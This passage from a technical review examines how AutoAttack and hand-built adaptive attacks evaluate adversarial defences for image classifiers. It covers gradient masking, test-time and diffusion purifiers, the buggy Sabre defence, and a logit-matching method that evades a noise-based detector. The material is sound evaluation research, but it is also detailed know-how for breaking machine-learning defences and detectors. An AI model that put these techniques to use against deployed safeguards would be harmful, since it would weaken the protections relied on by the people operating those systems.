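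DLR was weak against the last defence in the table because the defended model's logits tend to be almost equal for unfamiliar inputs, which makes the loss's denominator extremely small. Cross-entropy worked well against this defence but failed on defensive distillation, where DLR succeeded. These results support AutoAttack's use of both losses.

No indicator was positive for PGD on an undefended network (0% robust accuracy) or an adversarially trained one (48%). The unconstrained-attack indicator's results on six other published models are more doubtful. Auto-PGD failed to break some images on each model even with no limit on the radius, and Pintor and colleagues called all six evaluations unreliable. On one of these models, the network of Carmon and colleagues, the unlimited cross-entropy attack failed on four of the ten images checked. Yet later attacks have lowered AutoAttack's estimate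 for that network by only about 0.1 points. An attack can evidently fail in a huge search space and still work well within a small radius, so this indicator alone is weak evidence of a large overestimate.

Pintor and colleagues stress that a run with no positive indicators may still contain undetected errors, because the indicators cover only known faults. Using the indicators also makes an evaluation less automatic. A program can save the best point or add iterations, but a person usually has to design the new loss or approximation for an unfamiliar defence.

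### Cheap sanity checks

Other checks need only a few extra attack runs. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the number of successes against the number of iterations, at least for a few inputs. White-box attacks at a radius of 8/255 usually level off within 100 or 1,000 iterations, while black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. Athalye and colleagues suggest at least 100,000 points for random sampling. Each check can find a fault, but a pass is limited evidence:

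| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling the iterations breaks no more images | The search has stopped making progress | It may be stuck, and another loss or starting point may work |
| With a very large radius, the attack breaks every image | The attack can reach an error somewhere | It may miss errors within the normal radius |
| A black-box attack breaks fewer images than a white-box attack | The gradients give the attacker some useful information | Both attacks may be weak |
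| Random points reveal no errors where the gradient attack failed | Errors are not common in the allowed set | Rare errors may remain |

Defences have passed such checks and still had almost no robustness. Mustafa and colleagues reported that iterative attacks beat one-step attacks on their defence, that white-box attacks beat black-box ones, and that attack success rose with the radius until accuracy reached zero. AutoAttack later gave a robust accuracy of 0.28% for one of their networks, compared with the published 32.32%. These checks compared the attacks with one another, and all the attacks were too weak.

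*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) gives a milder example. PGD with 40 steps reduced the defence's accuracy to 44.83%, compared with 76.81% for one step and 70.13% for adversarial examples made on another network. Accuracy fell steadily as the radius grew and reached 0% when the radius was unlimited, and testing 100,000 random points revealed no further errors. The paper concludes that the defence does not mask gradients, which may be correct. However, AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy to 39.43%, so an evaluator who relied on PGD after the defence passed these checks would have overestimated robust accuracy by at least 5.4 points.

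A failed check is often more informative than a passed one. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) found that, even with an unlimited radius, PGD could not reduce accuracy to 0% on adversarial interpolation, a defence whose published robust accuracy was far too high. It also treats a large gap between a one-step attack and a much stronger attack as a warning, and found such a gap for both adversarial interpolation and feature scattering. This extends the older check, which indicates a problem only if the one-step attack is the more successful of the two.

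### AutoAttack's own warnings

In September 2021, Croce and Hein added automatic checks to AutoAttack for models that the standard version may not suit. Croce and colleagues describe warnings for the kinds of model that RobustBench excludes, such as those with random outputs. A warning means that the evaluator should use another version or design an adaptive attack. The absence of a warning shows only that the program did not detect any of these known obstacles.

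AutoAttack also gives the Square Attack warning that RobustBench uses to mark results as potentially unreliable. The maintainers added the warning because of Xiao and colleagues' network. The warning's threshold is 0.2 points, so it takes more than 20 additional successes to trigger it on 10,000 images. On 1,000 images it takes only three, so the warning can appear almost by chance when the sample is small.

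The warning does not measure how much error remains. Zhang and colleagues' MNIST network would probably trigger it, since Square Attack alone broke 91 more images than the best white-box attack did. Yet the network's certificate shows that AutoAttack overestimates its robust accuracy by at most 0.64 points. Square Attack had already broken most of the vulnerable images that the white-box attacks missed.

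The absence of a warning can be more misleading, as it was for the MeanSparse models. Pintor and colleagues object that a black-box attack is a slow and unreliable way to detect failed attacks, because it is harder to carry out than a white-box attack.

*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a way to defeat the check. Its training method produced networks with masked gradients on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Square Attack was partly effective against the individual networks, but random combinations of several networks defeated it too. The paper estimates that these combinations come close to the best known robust accuracies under AutoAttack. The warning for random outputs is more useful here because it doesn't depend on any attack succeeding.

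## Case studies: where fixed ensembles give the wrong answer

Three of AutoAttack's four attacks use gradients, and all four assume that a model gives the same output every time it sees the same image. RobustBench excludes the kinds of model that most often break these assumptions, but the attacks can still fail if the output of a network that meets all of RobustBench's conditions jumps unpredictably as its input changes, or if a programming error gives them a wrong gradient.

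### Why RobustBench excludes three kinds of model

Models with zero gradients often round their inputs. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth. Values of 0.42 and 0.43 both become 0.4, so the gradient is zero. Auto-PGD then has no gradient sign to use, and FAB can't compute its hyperplane. But a radius of 8/255 lets an attacker raise 0.42 to 0.451, which rounds to 0.5, so the rounding turns an allowed change of 0.031 into a change of 0.1. Of the four attacks, only Square Attack can find this change, and it is a black-box attack, a type usually weaker than gradient attacks. An evaluator can use a smooth approximation of the rounding in the backward pass, but Croce and colleagues argue that this repair is hard to standardise because it depends on the defence.

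Randomness in a model makes its losses unreliable as well as its gradients. Auto-PGD and Square Attack both keep the best point found so far, so a lucky draw can make a useless change look like progress. Averaging over many draws helps, but the evaluator still has to decide when an image counts as broken. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports an attack on a classifier that mislabelled even unmodified images on 5% to 10% of passes. An attacker could beat it by submitting the same image until the classifier mislabelled it.

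Some models run an optimisation loop that adjusts the image, or the network itself, before classifying. To get the exact gradient of a loop with 40 gradient steps, an attacker has to differentiate through all 40. This takes a lot of memory, and the gradient may vanish or explode. Ignoring the loop is easier, but the attack then follows the gradient of a different function from the one that classifies the image. Such loops are also slow. One defence took 407 times as long to classify an image as the network inside it took alone, so AutoAttack's maximum of 9,700 queries would take about as much computation as four million queries to that network.

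### A discontinuous network that RobustBench accepts

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) proposed the defence that earlier sections called "largest activations only". Each layer keeps its $k$ largest outputs and sets the others to zero. If a layer keeps one output out of 3.00, 2.99 and 1.00, it passes on (3.00, 0, 0). A tiny change to the image may raise the second output to 3.01, and the layer then passes on (0, 3.01, 0). The gradient at the original image does not reflect this jump, because it depends only on the output that the layer kept.

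Xiao and colleagues intended this disruption, writing that their function "purposely invalidates" the network's gradient at densely spaced points. But the network still satisfies all three of RobustBench's conditions, because its gradient is generally not zero, its output is deterministic and it has no optimisation loop.

AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy from 52.4% to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues then got 7.40%, the leaderboard's best known figure, by rerunning Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one. The attack was suitable, but its fixed budget in AutoAttack was far too small. If each restart had the usual 5,000 queries, an image that survived them all took 150,000 queries, about 15 times AutoAttack's maximum.

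Tramèr and colleagues brought robust accuracy even closer to zero on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with the same defence. Its published robust accuracy was 50.0%. When they ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find errors by chance. They therefore estimated the average slope of the loss around each point from 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image. Averaging over a wide neighbourhood smooths out small jumps and leaves the overall trend. After 100 steps of this attack, robust accuracy was 0.16%.

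That attack needs at least two million queries per image, about 200 times AutoAttack's maximum. Its result suggests that AutoAttack overestimated this defence's robust accuracy by about 18 points. The defence also appears to have ruined the adversarial training it was combined with, because the same architecture has robust accuracy above 40% with adversarial training alone.

### Nine defences that adapt at test time

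Defences with an optimisation loop usually add it to an already trained network. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine such defences on CIFAR-10 and compared each with its underlying network. The radius was 8/255 for all but closed-loop control, where it was 2/255.

| Defence | Published | Re-tested | Original network alone | Time to classify, compared with the original network |
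|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Neural ODE (Kang and colleagues) | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2 times |
| Attacking the input before classifying it (Wu and colleagues) | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46 times |
| Anti-adversary (Alfarra and colleagues) | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |
| AID-purifier (Hwang and colleagues) | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40 times |
| Reversing attacks with a self-supervised task (Mao and colleagues, 2021) | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 times |
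| Closed-loop control (Chen and colleagues) | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59 times |
| Self-supervised purification (Shi and colleagues) | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 times |
| Learned purification (Qian and colleagues) | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4 times |
| ADP, a generative purifier (Yoon and colleagues) | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 times |

The 34.5% for closed-loop control comes from a retrained copy; the originally published figure was 50%. All nine published figures were too high, by about 5 to 52 points. In the first five rows, the original network was already robust and the defence made it no more robust. The last four defences improved weak networks, but only ADP's gain was large. ADP is still less robust than ordinary adversarial training and takes far longer to run.

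Several of the original evaluations gave misleading results because of how people reused AutoAttack's output. Kang and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their defended model, and also ran it on the original network and tested the resulting images on the defended model. AutoAttack returns an image unchanged if the attack fails or the original network already mislabels the image. For a network with an ordinary accuracy of 85% and a robust accuracy of 54%, it changes only 31% of the images. The other 69% are clean, so testing the defended model on the full set mostly measures its ordinary accuracy.

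Croce, Gowal and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on the original network and kept the images with the highest loss, including those that had failed to cause an error. Robust accuracy for Stable Neural ODE was 60.9% with AutoAttack's images and 52.2% with the new ones. The same change lowered robust accuracy for Mao and colleagues' defence from 67.0% to 63.9%. In the original evaluation of that defence, AutoAttack had looked weaker than 50-step PGD, which should have raised suspicion.

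The anti-adversary defence makes Square Attack unreliable too. The defence moves each image to increase the network's confidence in its first prediction. This hardly ever changes the predicted class, but it makes the scores almost flat, and both PGD and Square Attack rely on differences between scores. RayS, which uses only the predicted class, measured a robust accuracy of 66.6% with and without the defence. Adversarial examples made on the original network lowered both figures to 63.7%, so the defence had added no robustness.

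No single attack was best on all nine defences. Adversarial examples made on another network broke some of them, while others required approximate gradients, averaging over random draws, or both. The attack on self-supervised purification averaged the gradients at every intermediate image of the purification loop. Auto-PGD was part of the best attack on eight of the defences, but a person had to choose what to differentiate.

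*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) follows this advice. It tests its defence with an ensemble of adaptive attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. The scoring is the same as AutoAttack's, but the choice of attacks depends on the defence.

### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into images by removing the noise in many small steps. DiffPure, a defence by Nie and colleagues, adds noise to the input to mask the perturbation and then uses a diffusion model to recover a clean image. The process is random and iterative, so it falls under two of RobustBench's exclusions.

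The original evaluation of DiffPure used AutoAttack. Storing every step for an ordinary backward pass would have taken too much memory, so the gradient was computed with the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, suspected that numerical errors in this calculation had weakened the attack. They replaced the many denoising steps with a few larger ones that remove the same total amount of noise, so that an ordinary backward pass would fit in memory. The resulting gradient is only approximate, but attacks that used it were much stronger.

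With PGD and averaging over random draws, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.38% using the adjoint method and 46.84% using the shorter process. The choice of attack mattered as well:

| Defence, $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255 (Lee and Kim) | Purifier treated as the identity in the backward pass | AutoAttack, improved gradients | PGD with averaging, improved gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 63.60% | 46.84% |
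| ADP | 66.91% | 59.53% | 33.48% |
| GDMP, another diffusion purifier | 75.59% | – | 24.06% |

AutoAttack's robust accuracy estimate was about 17 points too high on DiffPure and 26 on ADP, even with the better gradients. These gaps are much too large to be sampling error, although the tests used only 512 images. In $\ell_2$ at a radius of 0.5, the gaps were 2 and 6 points. The PGD attack ran for 200 iterations and averaged 20 draws per iteration, so its advantage may come from the amount of computation as well as how it handles randomness.

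The result for ADP is especially credible because two teams got almost the same figure. Croce, Gowal and colleagues measured 33.7% with 10 steps and 200 draws per step, and Lee and Kim measured 33.48% with 200 steps and 20 draws.

Estimates of DiffPure's robust accuracy continued to fall. *ADBM* (2024) gives an original figure of 71.29%, 51.13% under Lee and Kim's procedure, and 45.83% under a newer attack. The 51.13% differs from Lee and Kim's 46.84%, probably because the classifier behind the purifier was different. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also says that the first evaluation, which gave 70.64% under AutoAttack, overestimated the gains from purification.

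Stable Neural ODE gives a cleaner test of the gradient's role, because Lee and Kim kept AutoAttack and changed only the method of computing the gradient. Robust accuracy was 57.76% with the adjoint method and 49.28% with an ordinary backward pass. AutoAttack needs no tuning, but its result depends on whether the model's code supplies a useful gradient.

### Thirteen attacks built by hand

Tramèr and colleagues studied 13 defences from three leading conferences, chosen to cover a wide range of ideas. Nearly all the defence papers had tried an adaptive attack, but new attacks built with existing tools showed that every defence was substantially less robust than claimed. The original evaluators had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without working out how their own defence differed.

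Several evaluations had optimised a loss that could rise without bringing the attack closer to success. One defence has a detector $h_i$ for each class $i$ and predicts the class with the highest detector score. Its inventors' attack maximised

$$\max_{i\neq y}h_i(x').$$

Suppose the true class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 3. Raising both by 2 increases this loss from 3 to 5 but leaves the prediction unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues chose a target class $t$ and maximised

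$$h_t(x')-\max_{i\neq t}h_i(x')$$

until the target had the highest score. They then raised the target's score further so that the defence would not reject the input. Trying every wrong class in this way reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, with thresholds that reject 5% of clean images.

Other evaluations had simpler faults. An ensemble of models trained for diversity had a published accuracy of 48.4% at a radius of 0.01. Tripling PGD's step size alone reduced this to 26%, and adding more iterations, restarts and a second type of attack reduced it to 0%. Another ensemble of models passed its outputs through an exponential and then a logarithm, which cancel out mathematically but made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing these operations, changing the loss and adding restarts lowered its accuracy from 57% to under 5%.

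Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Croce and Hein tested some of the same defences in the same year, so we can compare the fixed ensemble with the handmade attacks:

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Handmade attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| New training loss, no adversarial training | Under 0.5% | 0.00% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 0% | 0.00% |
| ME-Net, no adversarial training | 15% | 18.2% |
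| ME-Net, adversarial training | 32% | 26.3% |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarial training | 0.16% | 18.50% |

The comparison is rough because AutoAttack used twice the radius on the diverse ensemble and modified settings on the randomised ME-Net models, and may have been run on slightly different versions of some networks. Still, it came close to the handmade attack or beat it in four of the five rows, and fell far short only on the discontinuous network.

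The comparison also favours AutoAttack because it leaves out defences that AutoAttack can't test. Several of the 13 reject suspicious inputs, one protects a speech recogniser, and another assumes the attacker can change only a limited number of pixels, a threat model AutoAttack doesn't support. For these defences, someone has to define a successful attack before any program can search for one.

### Sabre: when the code supplies the wrong gradient

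Sabre, a defence by Diallo and Patras, filters an image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. In a 2024 paper at a leading security conference, they tested it with AutoAttack and other standard attacks. They reported that the best attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% for earlier defences.

Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found signs of a faulty evaluation in the published results. Accuracy was about 93% at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.5, which is impossible in a correct evaluation because an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square at that radius. On a speech dataset, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under PGD.

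The cause was one line of code that replaced the filter's gradient with that of the identity function. This substitution is meant for operations that have no usable gradient, but the filter had one. Restoring the true gradient reduced robust accuracy to 0%. A fault like this weakens both Auto-PGD and FAB, so combining several gradient attacks gives little protection against it.

Diallo and Patras accepted that the attack worked and released three more versions of the code, all of which Carlini also attacked:

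| Version of Sabre | What misled the attack | Carlini's change | Result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The code replaced a good gradient with a poor one | Restore the true gradient | 0% |
| Second | A new rounding function sloped the wrong way almost everywhere | Treat the rounding as the identity in the backward pass | 0%, on a model Carlini trained |
| Third | Rounding to eight levels made the gradient zero | Leave out the rounding while attacking | 0% |
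| Fourth | Following the gradient raised accuracy to 100% | Step in the opposite direction | 4% |

AutoAttack's automatic warnings might have caught the zero gradient in the third version, but a check for zero gradients would miss a nonzero gradient that points the wrong way. Carlini didn't establish why reversing the step worked on the fourth version.

Diallo and Patras replied to an advance copy of Carlini's criticisms of the evaluation. They said that accuracy rose under attack because the filter also removes noise already in the clean samples, and that they had used the identity gradient to ensure the code was differentiable. By "adaptive attacks" they had meant methods that pick the best of several attacks for each sample, and they had left attacks designed specifically against Sabre for future work. They considered gradient-free attacks outside their threat model. They accepted the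 grey-image argument in theory, but said that "this does not guarantee that any attack method would find such perturbations".

The last point wrongly equates robust accuracy with an attack's result, which can only overestimate it. Carlini also answered that an attacker who can compute gradients doesn't have to use them, so a white-box threat model includes gradient-free attacks. The reply used "adaptive attack" in a different sense, which explains why the evaluation relied on standard methods, but those methods could not show how well Sabre would withstand an attacker who had studied it.

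### Is AutoAttack too strong?

By contrast, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that the benchmark is unrealistically hard, because AutoAttack at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 changes images so much that a simple detector would catch nearly all of them.

Their detector measures how strongly each spatial frequency is present in the image, or in the network's internal features, and passes these measurements to a standard classifier. They multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its examples that the detector missed. The results below are for an undefended CIFAR-10 network, with a random forest as the detector's classifier:

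| Attack (Lorenz and colleagues) | Success without a detector | Success when the detector sees the image | Success when the detector sees internal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 100% | 0.00% | 0.33% |
| PGD | 99.27% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.33% | 47.00% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 42.67% | 40.67% |

The detector works very well against AutoAttack but does little better than guessing against DeepFool. AutoAttack was easier to detect at higher resolution, and its success rate against the image-based detector fell from 11.0% on 32-pixel ImageNet images to 4.3% on 64-pixel ones.

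These results do not show that AutoAttack misjudges robust accuracy. Robust accuracy covers every perturbation up to the radius, including subtle ones, so AutoAttack needs to find only one that causes an error, however conspicuous. The network in the test was undefended, so much smaller perturbations would have caused errors, but Auto-PGD uses the whole radius. Anyone who considers 8/255 too large can run AutoAttack at a smaller radius.

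The detector also changes the defence under test. A white-box attacker knows about the detector and must find an input that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. Lorenz and colleagues attacked only the classifier, so their figures measure how easily a detector catches attacks that were not designed to avoid it.

Tramèr and colleagues showed how much this can matter with a different detector, which adds noise to an input and checks whether the logits change abnormally. Its published detection rate was 71.4% at the same radius of 8/255. PGD's examples gave themselves away by being unusually confident, while those of Carlini and Wagner's attack were unusually close to the decision boundary. The new attack instead took an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and minimised

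$$\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2,$$

where $z$ is the vector of logits. The perturbed image then looked to the detector much like an ordinary member of the wrong class. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of its examples with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

That classifier was undefended too. Matching another image's logits is much harder on an adversarially trained network, so a detector might add some protection there. The frequency detector may also be harder to fool than this one, but testing that would require attacking the frequency detector and its classifier together.

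The objection is stronger as a criticism of what the benchmark measures. A ranking on small images under one norm may be a poor guide to security in practice, and the RobustBench paper itself warns that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in deployment. This limits what we can learn from robust accuracy, even when AutoAttack estimates it accurately.

### When to reject or accept a claim

If the complete defence reliably misclassifies the adversarial examples saved from a fixed ensemble, those examples justify rejecting a robust accuracy claim that is too high, whether or not the attack suited the model.

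Evaluators should provisionally accept a high robust accuracy only for an ordinary deterministic network, such as one trained adversarially with no extra component at test time. If a defence adds a component to a robust network, they should also attack the original network and test the highest-loss images on the complete defence, then attack the complete defence using checked gradients. Passing a fixed set of attacks is also weak evidence that a language model is robust to an attacker who adapts to the defence.
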